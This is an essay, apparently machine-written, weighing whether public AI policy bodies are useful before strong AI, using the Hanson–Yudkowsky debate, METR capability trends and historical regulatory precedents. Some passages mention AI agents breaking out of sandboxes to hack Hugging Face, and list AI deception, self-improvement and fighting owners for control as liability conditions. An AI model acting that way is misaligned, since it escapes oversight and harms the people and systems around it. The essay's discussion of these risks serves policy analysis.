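# When AI policy bodies become useful: before or after strong AI

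## AI policy bodies, narrow AI and strong AI

An AI policy body is a public institution whose remit is artificial intelligence itself. It may advise on AI, set standards for it, test it, license it or forbid some uses of it. Governments have set up several since 2023. People still disagree, as they did before these bodies existed, about whether such a body has anything useful to do before there is strong AI, meaning a system that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work.

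By 2016, Andrew McAfee, co-author of *The Second Machine Age*, had written that "it's way too early for explicit AI policy", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had told the BBC that it was "much too early to think about regulation". Brundage and Bryson (2016) quoted both men in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* and disagreed with them. They wrote that people who wanted to wait usually argued that AI was still at an early stage and that misguided policy could hold back a technology with large benefits. They replied that AI was hardly at an early stage when billions of people used it to search the web, plan routes and talk to their phones. They also argued that governments do much more than restrict technology, since they fund research and enforce common standards that let companies work together.

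Brundage and Bryson added that much AI policy already existed, including some aimed at AI, some that affected it indirectly, and some that should take account of it but did not. The US Department of Transportation had told Google's parent company that a self-driving car could legally count as its own driver. Federal rules covered drones, some of which make some decisions without a pilot. The Department of Defense had stated a position, though not a very clear one, on weapons that choose their own targets.

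The examples in this reply show that governments could make sensible AI policy in 2016, but they leave open whether anyone needed a new institution to make it. Transport officials answered the question about cars, defence officials answered the one about weapons, and no AI body was involved in either.

### What counts as an AI policy body

An AI policy body most closely resembles a sector agency, which regulates one field such as roads, aviation or medicines. A sector agency deals with AI only as part of its field. A road regulator examines driving software because, like the brakes, it is part of a car.

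A legislature can pass any AI law it likes and often creates the AI policy body, but AI is one of hundreds of items on its agenda. An expert panel disbands after writing its report. An AI policy body may also only advise, but it still exists the following year, when the advice is out of date. A company's safety board binds only that company, which appoints the board and can dissolve it.

People who argue about "regulating AI" often have only the heaviest powers in mind. The full range, from weakest to strongest, looks roughly like this:

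1. Study. The body follows the research and measures what AI systems can do, with whatever access it can get.
2. Advise. It tells ministers, other agencies or the public what it thinks. Nobody has to listen.
3. Collect reports. Companies must tell it about certain things, such as accidents or very large training runs.
4. Set standards. It writes down what a safe or well-documented system looks like. Even a voluntary standard can acquire force when insurers and large customers insist on it.
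5. Test. It examines a system itself, before or after release.
6. License. Nobody may release or operate a certain kind of system without its permission.
7. Halt. It can order a company to withdraw a system or to stop developing one.

The order is rough, since a test that companies may decline takes less legal force than a report they must file. Not every power on the list exists to restrict companies. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes policies that restrict an activity from policies that enable one by creating the right conditions. A testing standard can do both, by keeping some products off the market and giving a small company a way to show buyers that its product works.

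Hassabis has since proposed a body that is a borderline case under the definition. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes an institution that could screen frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers mount. According to Deutscher's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026), it would be modeled on FINRA, a nonprofit that regulates American brokers, is funded by their fees and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency. AI companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, 30 days before general release, though the assessment could later become mandatory. The body would update its tests every quarter.

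A group of laboratories that voluntarily submit to tests is not a public institution, but it is near enough to count if it sits under a government agency that can enforce its findings. Hassabis's proposal would start as something like the voluntary group and could end close to a licensing authority, so whether it counts as a public institution could change over time.

### Narrow AI, strong AI and the models in between

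Narrow AI means a system that its makers built for one kind of task, such as driving a car or reading X-rays. Strong AI also goes by the name of artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, defines AGI as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities the brain has", which is close to the sense that matters here. (The philosopher John Searle, who coined the phrase "strong AI" in 1980, meant something else by it: that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind.)

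These definitions work well enough at the extremes but are hard to apply in between. Suppose a company takes a general-purpose language model, already used to write code, draft contracts and answer medical questions, and connects it to a delivery robot. The system is narrow in its use, because the robot does a single job. But the model inside does hundreds of jobs, and its developer did not build it for any particular one. Yet it is not strong AI if it fails at much of the work that an ordinary office clerk can do.

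The local road agency can check that the robot stops at kerbs. But if the developer updates the general-purpose model that runs the robot, perhaps to improve its legal drafting, the robot's behaviour may change too, along with that of every other machine running the same model. This raises the question of who should oversee the update, which hardly arose in 2016, when driving systems were built only for driving. A body responsible for AI in general might have a role here that a road agency does not, even when the model is well short of strong AI.

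The upper boundary is no clearer. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither offered a definition or a test. The society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed. One, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar environments without instructions, and the system must work out the goal. Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

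That gap should worry anyone who wants a policy body to begin work when strong AI arrives. Such a plan needs a trigger, a condition lawmakers set in advance for when a rule starts to apply, such as a test result or an amount of computing power. Without one, the plan doesn't specify when the body should begin. If lawmakers had chosen 80% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would have fallen well short of the trigger or gone well past it, depending on a piece of connecting software.

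### Two comparisons and three claims

In this dispute, an AI policy body counts as useful if its decisions produce better results than leaving the problem to existing agencies and courts, and better results than making the same decisions later.

To be useful now, an AI policy body has to improve on what existing agencies already do, and acting now has to be better than waiting. If a road agency already collects reports of every crash involving a self-driving car, an AI body that collects them again only adds paperwork. A standard for testing whether a model can help someone break into computer networks would probably be better if experts wrote it in 2028 rather than 2026, because they will know more by then. But companies would have released models for two years without any such test. Whether the early standard is worth having depends on what those models do.

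Opponents of an early body tend to run together three claims:

- The body could do nothing useful yet, because nobody knows enough to decide anything.
- The body would do harm, because it would slow down good work or fix the wrong rules in place.
- Existing agencies suffice.

These claims need different evidence. A single good early decision refutes the claim that a body could do nothing useful, but not the claim about harm, since ten bad decisions may outweigh it. If existing agencies suffice now, they may still suffice after strong AI arrives, so that claim is not about timing. The car and weapons policies that Brundage and Bryson cited are strong evidence against the claim that nobody knows enough, but if anything they support the claim that existing agencies suffice.

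The 2016 phrase "too early" could mean either that a policy body would be idle or that it would be harmful. Hassabis has since been more specific. In October 2026 he argued against writing rules before people understand the technology better, and made the claim about harm directly: "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation" (reported by Kanchwala in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Three months earlier he had called for a watchdog. Kanchwala sees a tension between the October remark and Hassabis's warning that same month that the industry is heading for a serious security incident within about two years unless safety standards rise. These positions need not conflict. An institution can be useful before it is time to write rules, because a body that tests models and has few rules to enforce is one way to find out which rules would be wrong.

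### The Collingridge dilemma

Acting early is hard to compare with acting later because of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know the effects, changing it has become slow and expensive.

Chesterman's *When to Regulate AI* uses the motor car to illustrate how hard it is to foresee a technology's harms early. In 1906, before many people had cars, a British Royal Commission studied their dangers and thought the chief one was the dust they threw up. Transport now produces about a quarter of all energy-related carbon dioxide emissions. The commissioners could see dust behind cars on country roads, but no amount of diligence would have let them foresee the effect on the climate. However, a commission reports only once, so the example is stronger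 evidence against relying on a single early verdict than against having a body that keeps studying the technology.

Governments can regulate a technology too early or too late, and *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) gives an example of each. The United States limited stem-cell research in 2001, and its researchers then fell behind. With social media, governments did little for two decades and then struggled with the harms. The dilemma describes the harm from each mistake but does not by itself favour acting early or late.

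Rules, like technologies, can become locked in. Officials write a rule early, with poor information. Companies then design their products around it, lawyers learn it, and some firms come to profit from it. By the time the rule proves wrong, it is hard to change. Whole institutions can become locked in just as easily.

Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting and thought it more promising to keep decisions flexible or reversible, so that mistakes are easier to undo. This is possible with a testing standard, which a regulator can withdraw, but not with a model once its developer has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and thousands of people have copied them.

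A related problem is the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. Carvão and colleagues note that it compounds the dilemma, but it is a separate problem. Even a regulator who knew every effect of a new model would be late if a law took three years to pass and a new model came out every few months.

### Where capability stands in December 2026

How late depends on how fast AI is improving. The most widely cited measure comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports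 horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and finds that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, reworked the calculation to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

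Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for a model. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models had passed that easier range by March 2025, so it cannot explain the growth since then.

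A 50% success rate is a low standard for work where failure is dangerous, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones. METR also found that models do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. A measure built mostly on software cannot show how close a model is to doing the whole range of human intellectual work.

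Still, the rate matters to anyone designing an institution. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two. Suppose an AI policy body has a lead time of two years between the decision to create it and its first enforceable decision. Legislators would design it when models had a 27-hour horizon, and if the trend held, its first order would apply to models with a 2,700-hour horizon, more than a year of one person's full-time work.

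Forecasts of strong AI now fall within a similar span. Hassabis wrote in July 2026 that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". By October, according to Kanchwala, he expected it in two to three years, which points to 2028 or 2029. Earlier in the year he had said three to five years. He has suggested a demanding test for AGI, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, has instead forecast AI that is "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks". Kanchwala traces that forecast to remarks in January 2025, when Amodei gave it two to three years, which points to between January 2027 and January 2028.

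Hassabis and Amodei both run companies competing to build strong AI, and both could easily be wrong by years. But if a legislature voted for a new body this month and waited two years for its first enforceable decision, that decision would come in December 2028. This is within Hassabis's range and most of a year after Amodei's ends.

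## The argument that nothing useful can be decided before strong AI exists

A body that gave its first order in December 2028 would still need to know what to order, and the oldest argument for waiting is that it could not know. Its supporters rarely set out every step, but the argument comes down to four premises:

1. People can control a technology only if they know its concrete design.
2. Nobody will know the design of strong AI until somebody has built it or nearly built it.
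3. The problems of strong AI will appear gradually, which leaves time to respond.
4. Resources saved now will buy more later.

If all four claims are true, a body set up early can only guess, and its budget would do more good if saved for later. The argument needs the claims about gradual change and saved resources to show that waiting would do little harm. Ignorance alone would not justify waiting, since people insure their houses without knowing how a fire might start.

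### Hanson's comparison with organisations

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and former AI researcher, has made this argument most fully. From the late 2000s he debated the dangers of AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, his co-blogger at the time and one of the first people to write about them. Hanson mostly asked how much effort people should put into controlling future AI and said little about public institutions, but his reasoning applies to any institution meant to prepare for strong AI.

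In 2017 Hanson compared AI systems with organisations. Firms, cities and nations are more powerful than any individual and in a sense smarter, yet people keep them mostly under control through law, competition, social norms and politics. People do this without approving each action in advance or knowing in detail what motivates the organisation. A firm's owners have good reason to keep it in order, so outsiders don't have to study its internal management. Hanson asked why these controls should stop working when the firm runs on AI. Since people knew so little about future systems, he thought it better to mostly wait.

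Hanson (2022) argued in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* that if an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending them to waiting passengers, the taxi firm would notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm or an army could do more damage before anyone cut off its supplies. But Hanson noted that managers and generals already stage coups from time to time, and argued that one firm's coup is no great threat to its neighbours. Where bystanders are at risk, as they are from cars and nuclear plants, he thought liability insurance was enough.

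Robin Hanson made this argument in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI. He said that if people in the year 1000 had been asked to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy, it would have been silly for them to found a field of study on any of these. In *AI risk, again* (2023), he used the year 1500 instead, when people could have done little to work out how to control the organisations and weapons of the twentieth century. He granted in the interview that engineers plan for accidents that never happen, but they do this for a particular nuclear plant, going through every part that could break, and every pair of parts, and changing the design where the result looks bad.

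The medieval examples are persuasive only to someone who already thinks strong AI is remote. Hanson himself said that people should start building a field when the work would take roughly as long as the time left before anyone needs it. In 2019 he put human-level AI at least a century away, and perhaps several. Many researchers estimated 40 or 50 years, but he distrusted that figure because they gave dates about twice as far off when asked when most people would lose their jobs. He preferred to ask people who had worked in one area of AI for 20 years how far that area had progressed. By his rule, though, someone who expects strong AI in three years should already have started building the field.

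### The exception for a sudden jump

Hanson accepts that people would have to act early in one large exception, a scenario he and Yudkowsky call "foom". A small team finds a big improvement to its AI, the improved system finds more, and within hours to months it is better than the rest of the world put together at some decisive task, such as stealing resources or improving itself. Courts, competitors and governments could no longer restrain it, so its safety would depend on what people had done beforehand.

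Hanson also compared two ways strong AI might arrive. If it will arrive all at once, with an equal chance each year and an average wait of two centuries, the chance that it arrives next year is one in 200. He agreed that half a percent is high enough to do something about. If strong AI will instead be the sum of a great many small advances, the wait might turn out 10% longer or shorter than expected, and nobody needs to prepare for it to arrive next year.

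So for Hanson the question is how "lumpy" progress is, and he thinks not very. In every academic field, the few most-cited papers account for a fairly small fraction of all citations. The performance of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. He said he would change his mind if studies showed that a better architecture could make one AI system 10 or 100 times as good as its rivals.

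*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023) rejects this use of history. It grants that people know too little about control, as they did in 1500, but argues that nobody in 1500 was a decade or two away from a machine more intelligent than a hundred John von Neumanns, which might wipe out humanity if they failed to control it. A comment below the essay, evidently Hanson's, fairly objects that the machine has its superior intelligence only after the jump, so that intelligence cannot explain why its owners failed to notice its early growth. Another commenter replied that owners might miss it anyway, because developers had no good measure of a model's dangerous qualities and no automatic cut-off for its training. If so, a policy body could usefully work on such a measure before anyone knows the design of strong AI.

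### The argument from AI researchers, and its 2026 form

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, compared regulating AI with regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them. He added, according to Gizmodo's *Meta's Chief AI Guy Says Don't Regulate Us*, that no AI system could yet rival a cat at learning, and that people who warned of danger wanted to use safety as a pretext for capturing the regulators. A legislator in 1925 knew nothing about pressurised cabins or jet engines, so could not have written sensible rules for either, though governments were already regulating propeller planes. But a requirement to report every crash would have made sense in 1925 and still made sense for jets.

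In 2018, less than five years before ChatGPT appeared, Rachel Lomasky, who works in AI, wrote that it was "far too soon to begin forming policy on AI". The essay, *AI May Teach Us Many Lessons… When It Arrives*, was part of a Cato Unbound debate about robot citizenship that followed Saudi Arabia's decision to make a robot named Sophia a citizen. Lomasky expected general intelligence some day but thought it so distant that nobody could tell what form it would take. As a warning to forecasters, Lomasky cited a medical journal's 1966 prediction that a computer could treat several hundred psychiatric patients an hour, and wrote that fifty years later the apps that did something similar were little more than toys.

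Lomasky also complained that members of Congress had just questioned Mark Zuckerberg without understanding how Facebook makes money. This complaint has little to do with timing, since legislators may be just as ignorant after strong AI arrives. One remedy is to give the work to a specialised body. Ryan Calo, another contributor to the debate, agreed that the questions a genuine AI might raise were at least a century away, but concluded that people should look instead at the decisions algorithms were already making.

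Some still make this argument now that much stronger models exist. Edesess (2026), a mathematician and economist, wrote *We don't know enough yet about AI to regulate it* in April, after Anthropic's Mythos model had rapidly found security flaws in widely used software. Anthropic kept the model from the public and shared it with about 50 large technology firms so that they could fix the flaws. Edesess thought this wise and asked how anyone could have written a regulation that required it. He wants the industry to form a consortium to develop standards, while governments wait, monitor developments carefully and limit themselves to light oversight.

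A government that monitors AI carefully needs people who understand it. If those people form a permanent public institution, they are already an AI policy body, though of the weakest kind.

### Rules that need little knowledge of the design

Hanson himself supplied a good counterexample to the premise that control takes knowledge of a concrete design. In *Foom Liability* (2023) he proposed that the owners of an AI system should pay for certain harms even if they had taken every care. Lawyers call this strict liability, and people who use dynamite or keep tigers are already subject to it. The owner would owe damages of

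D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed amount greater than zero, F is a multiplier greater than one, and N is how many of eight conditions helped to cause the harm. The conditions include self-improvement, intentional deception, fighting the owners for control and stealing other people's property. If lawmakers set M at $10 million and F at 2, an AI that did $10 million of harm under three of the conditions would cost its owner $160 million. Owners who might not be able to pay would have to carry insurance.

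No court could collect damages after a successful foom. Hanson proposes making near misses so expensive that owners take the precautions that would also prevent the worst case. Yudkowsky, who thinks foom is far more likely than Hanson does, said the scheme could help if governments enforced it worldwide.

A legislature could pass this law without knowing how strong AI will work. Courts might need to know more when a case came up, since deciding whether a system deceived anyone on purpose takes experts and access to records. Somebody would also have to set the insurance requirement. A response with the same title, *Foom liability*, suggests cover of about $10 billion to $100 billion for the most ambitious laboratories, and argues that whoever has to pay will study the risks more carefully than politicians would. Gabriel Weil's related plan, discussed in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with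 Gabriel Weil* (2024), would let people sue AI companies over disasters that were nearly catastrophic. Both plans work mainly through courts, so they count against the premise about design but do little to show that anyone needs an AI policy body.

Incident reports and access for testers are closer to the work of such a body. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable". He said the sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep the agents away from outside systems, were leaky and badly designed.

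If he is right, a public body could have required developers to report escapes and to let outsiders try to break the sandboxes. It would have needed to know about computer security, an established field, and very little about strong AI. These measures would have been useful in July, though they might not contain a much more capable system, which could find a way out that no tester had thought of.

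Edesess's question about Mythos has a similar answer. Nobody could have written a rule in 2024 that named the 50 firms, but a legislature could have required developers to submit any model with unusual hacking ability to a public tester before release, and left the tester to advise on what to do next. Edesess wonders whether Anthropic's choice was unfair to the companies outside the 50, yet the arrangement he praises leaves that choice to Anthropic alone.

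### Whether present models are early versions of strong AI

If strong AI turns out to be a larger or better-trained version of today's language models, researchers already have a good part of its design. LeCun denies that it will be. At Brown University in spring 2026, he said that the industry had invested hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that language models would reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS". He favours "world models", which learn from images, video and other noisy data to predict the results of actions. A system with such a model can plan by comparing these predictions. Brown University (2026) also reported that AMI Labs, the company LeCun founded to pursue this approach, had raised over $1 billion.

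LeCun also thinks the two kinds of system would need different safety methods. In a talk that *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, he said that future systems should be controllable and safe by design, whereas developers make language models safe by fine-tuning, which is further training after the main training. On this view, two years spent learning to test language models might not prepare a policy body to test future systems.

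In 2023 LeCun said that language models could not plan or really reason. That claim has held up poorly, since it is hard to see how public models could complete the long software tasks in METR's tests without planning in the ordinary sense of the word. By October 2026 LeCun had made an exception for mathematics and software. He told an audience in Seoul that outside those fields, AI still only reproduces knowledge that people have accumulated (Park 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, in Korean).

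He could still be right that language models will never understand the physical world well enough, since their success at programming is weak evidence about whether they will. His company depends on this prediction, and Anthropic and OpenAI depend on the opposite one.

A policy body could start work without knowing whether strong AI will be a language model or a system that plans in predicted video. Its powers to demand reports and enter laboratories would apply to both, and so would most of what its staff knew about security. Tests that rely on reading a model's written reasoning might be useless for a system that plans in video. They would still be worth developing if people kept using language models, because language-model agents have already broken into Hugging Face. Hanson made the general point in 2019, when he said it was a fine time to deal with actual problems such as hacking and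 deepfakes, but objected to working on the problems of systems that nobody had seen.

### Gradual change and the time it leaves

Hanson expects AI to come to dominate the economy over roughly a decade, sometime in the next few centuries, and thinks a decade is plenty of time for ordinary testing to find problems. LeCun said in Seoul that AI evolves gradually across many fields, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and rule mankind. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a related view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without resembling a separate species.

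The record since 2019 supports Hanson's claim that progress would be smooth more than his claim that strong AI is far off. METR's time horizons have grown through repeated doublings, and no single team has leapt past the rest of the world. But at the current rate the horizons grow about a hundredfold in two years. Each step is small compared with the total growth, but a legislature could miss most of them while debating one bill.

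Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, replied to Hanson with a list of reasons for urgency that do not need foom. He drafted it in August 2017 and published it later. The reasons are about alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the values their makers intend:

- Property rights may not protect people once AI systems are far more capable than they are, even if many systems improve together and none takes over alone.
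- Giving an AI the right values is an extra burden on its design and is likely to make it more expensive to run. If the first human-level systems lack those values, safer ones may never catch up with them.
- AI systems may take control of the economy at a pace that is slow for them but quick for people. Human values could end up with a very small share of the future before anyone solves the problem.
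- Systems far more intelligent than people may follow soon after human-level ones, and could use propaganda or clever arguments to change what people believe and want.

The last of these comes close to assuming the fast jump, an assumption Dai wanted to avoid. The point about expensive safety matters most for a public body. Hanson relies partly on competition to keep organisations in order, but here the firm that took more care would be at a competitive disadvantage. A rule that applied to every firm would remove that disadvantage, and no firm can make such a rule alone.

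Hanson answered that speed was irrelevant, and that waiting still makes sense if people get enough warning and can move resources to the problem quickly enough. He also thought that strong AI was not remotely close. When Dai quoted the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who gave a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within 10 years and a 35% chance within 20, Hanson called the numbers crazy and offered to bet against them.

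Hanson's answer is sound if the warning is clear and somebody with authority acts on it. Dai replied that people could reasonably believe they had already passed the warning signs, which is easier to believe in 2026 than it was then. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Roger Myerson wants people to try to understand AI's possible effects now, in case they discover the harm "only after it is too late to avert". He looks for ways to encourage higher safety standards without formal government regulation, rather than concluding that everything must wait for a regulator.

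### What money cannot buy later

The argument for saving is much stronger over a century than over three years. At a real return of 5% a year, a dollar grows to about $131 in a century but only to $1.16 in three years. Hanson's advice to invest now and spend later followed naturally from his forecast, but someone who accepts the forecasts of Hassabis or Amodei would gain only about 16 cents on each dollar by waiting.

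Hanson also argued that solving a problem depends mostly on total resources, and much less on how long people work on it. Dai doubted that this holds for research, because a funder can save money for later, but a researcher who does nothing today does not create an extra researcher later. By then, AI safety may have plenty of money and too few people who know how to use it. Other participants said that fifty mediocre physicists would not have found general relativity, and fifty Einsteins would not have found it fifty times as fast. One commenter disagreed, arguing that many teams working separately do improve the odds when a problem needs a single breakthrough that a small team could make.

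Much of what a policy body needs is ordinary, but some of it takes time to develop. New inspectors have to learn how laboratories work, and companies have to learn which inspectors they can trust with secrets. Missing records are even harder to make up for later. If nobody collects reports of AI incidents in 2026, a policy body in 2029 won't be able to tell whether such incidents have become more common, however large its budget.

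Hanson's position has some merit. Skills go out of date quickly in a fast-changing field, and good people may leave an agency that has nothing to do. Hanson also worried that if experts keep warning that the robots are about to arrive, the public will learn to ignore them, perhaps just before the warning comes true. These are reasons to start small and to be careful with predictions. Hanson himself supported a small effort, with perhaps a dozen or even a hundred people working on the subject at any given time. In 2019 he said that it might be time to set up a tracking system to determine when everyone else should start.

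### Hanson, LeCun and Hassabis now

Hassabis has changed his position the most since 2016. His proposal for a standards body shows that he thinks an institution should be created now, but that most of the rules it might later enforce should wait.

LeCun has changed his position much less. In June 2026, after the United States blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models, he compared the ban to banning the printing press (Kitson, 2026, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*). In October he told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with AI agents. But in Seoul that month, he returned to the subject of jets and said that developing AI is safer than building them if people set proper safety standards. Park reports the remark as an argument against slowing AI down. It also depends on someone setting the standards, and in aviation public agencies do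 most of that work.

Hanson held to his view when chatbots alarmed many people. In March 2023 he wrote that it looked "way too early to learn much" about controlling future systems, and that he would rather work on controls once serious problems appeared. In June 2024 he was still adjusting his liability plan, noting that most of the extra damages should go to a wider group than the victims. The plan shows that he objected only to decisions that depend on details nobody has yet.

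That objection holds for detailed technical rules. A law passed in 2026 that prescribed how a strong AI must store its goals would almost certainly be wrong, and a law that permanently set the test score at which a model becomes dangerous might be wrong too. The case against having any policy body is much weaker. A law that gave inspectors the right to examine new models could work for systems nobody has designed yet, provided the inspectors had learned by then what to look for.

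## Bodies set up before their technology matured

Four cases test the claim that an early body can only guess. American aircraft inspectors had more than thirty years to learn what to look for before they had to approve a jet airliner. Britain limited how long researchers could grow human embryos decades before anyone could reach that limit. American scientists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering within three years of first joining DNA from different organisms. An international authority has overseen deep-seabed mining since 1994, though nobody has yet mined there commercially.

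### Aircraft before jets

President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. It made the Department of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft as fit to fly, setting traffic rules and investigating crashes. The department's first regulations took effect about seven months later, on 31 December. Airlines and manufacturers had lobbied for the act because they thought the public would not trust flying without it. The first jet airliner, Britain's de Havilland Comet, did not begin carrying passengers until May 1952, and Pan American started flying the Boeing 707 in October 1958.

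LeCun's comparison with jet airliners applies well to the technical standards of 1926 but much less well to the regulators' powers. A manufacturer had to satisfy an inspector that a new design was safe before an airline could sell tickets on it, and pilots needed licences. Both requirements applied to biplanes and 707s alike because neither depends on how the engine works.

The standards needed much more work. In 1954 two Comets broke up in flight. British investigators put a Comet fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure inside it to imitate thousands of flights, until the cabin split. Repeated pressurisation had cracked the metal far sooner than the designers expected. The officials who approved the Comet had not foreseen this, even with the finished aircraft in front of them. In 1957, before the 707 entered service, American regulators wrote new take-off and landing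 rules for turbine-powered airliners.

Congress also moved the regulator's work to a new authority in 1938. In 1956 two propeller airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. Two years later Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency and gave it control of the airspace that civil and military aircraft shared.

Aviation is a good precedent for an early body that has work to do at once. Planes were already crashing in 1926, so inspectors learned from real accidents, and when jets arrived the government had engineers and crash investigators with long experience. It is a much weaker precedent for a body that would have no work until its technology appeared.

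### The 14-day limit on embryo research

In July 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Parliament put the limit into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which also created an authority to license each research project. The limit falls at about the time the primitive streak appears, a line of cells that marks the future axis of the body. After that, an embryo can no longer split into twins.

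*The 14-Day Embryo Rule* (Greely, 2022) points out that for most of the rule's life, nobody could keep a human embryo alive outside the body for more than about seven days. In 2016 two research groups reached 12 or 13 days. The committee had therefore set its limit 32 years before the limit began to restrict anyone. It needed some textbook embryology and a judgement about what the public would accept, but it did not have to forecast when or how scientists would approach the limit.

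Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, doubts that this was much of an achievement. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she argues that the limit had little if any effect on scientists' freedom when Parliament agreed to it. It may have been only a "pragmatic symbol" of what the public would accept. Scientists began asking for an extension once they could see a way to grow embryos past day 14.

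Smajdor is right that a rule against doing what nobody can do is easy to keep, so the 14-day limit's long survival is weak evidence that it was the right one. But the limit did have an effect before 2016, because it helped Parliament permit research up to day 14. In 1985 a bill to ban embryo research won a large majority at its second reading in the House of Commons and failed only because it ran out of time.

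The 1990 act's definition of an embryo lasted less well, because it relied on fertilisation, which cloning does not involve. In 2001 a High Court judge ruled that the act did not cover cloned embryos, and Parliament rushed through a law against placing one in a woman's womb. Higher courts reversed the ruling, but Parliament still rewrote the definition in 2008. Greely raises a similar problem about "model embryos", which researchers make without an egg and a sperm.

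In December 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that advises on ethics, recommended raising the limit from 14 to 30 days. Researchers could then study how the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, closes and how organs begin to form. The council expects benefits such as higher IVF success rates and fewer miscarriages. Each project that went past day 14 would have to justify its own time limit, which the licensing authority would enforce.

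Greely had argued in 2022 for a limit of four or five weeks, because miscarried or aborted embryos of that age are very hard to obtain for research. Both proposals are based largely on what researchers need to see, while Warnock's was based on what an embryo is at a given age. Smajdor objects that the scientists who promise the benefits also stand to gain the most. The existing limit is still law. If Parliament changes it, the licensing authority set up in 1990 will already be there to supervise the new research, and that authority may prove more useful than the limit.

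### Recombinant DNA

In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The group planned to put the combined DNA into the bacterium next. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, told Berg how dangerous he thought this was, and Berg put the experiment on hold. A year later Herbert Boyer described a method that made combining DNA much easier.

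In July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments, and everyone did, although some disagreed. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California, together with some lawyers, officials and journalists, and agreed to end the pause. They recommended four grades of precautions, from light to strict, and named a class of experiments that nobody should do yet. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American research in the field, issued similar guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. The NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee oversaw the guidelines.

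People often cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can deal with a danger in advance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, commissioned a study to check that basic story. In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) found that the scientists had known very little about the danger. They had no standard way to estimate the risk and often called it speculative. Judging it took virology, bacteriology and epidemiology, which most of them had not studied. They knew that laboratory mutants tend to be feeble, but not that microbes in nature take up foreign DNA all the time, which makes artificial combinations less strange than they seemed.

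The dangers turned out to be close to zero. The NIH relaxed its guidelines as the evidence came in, and amended them nearly 30 times in about 35 years. By 1995 most of the experiments needed no special permission, and good high schools taught some of them. Most of the rules did not last, but the people who wrote them had expected to loosen them and had arranged for regular reviews.

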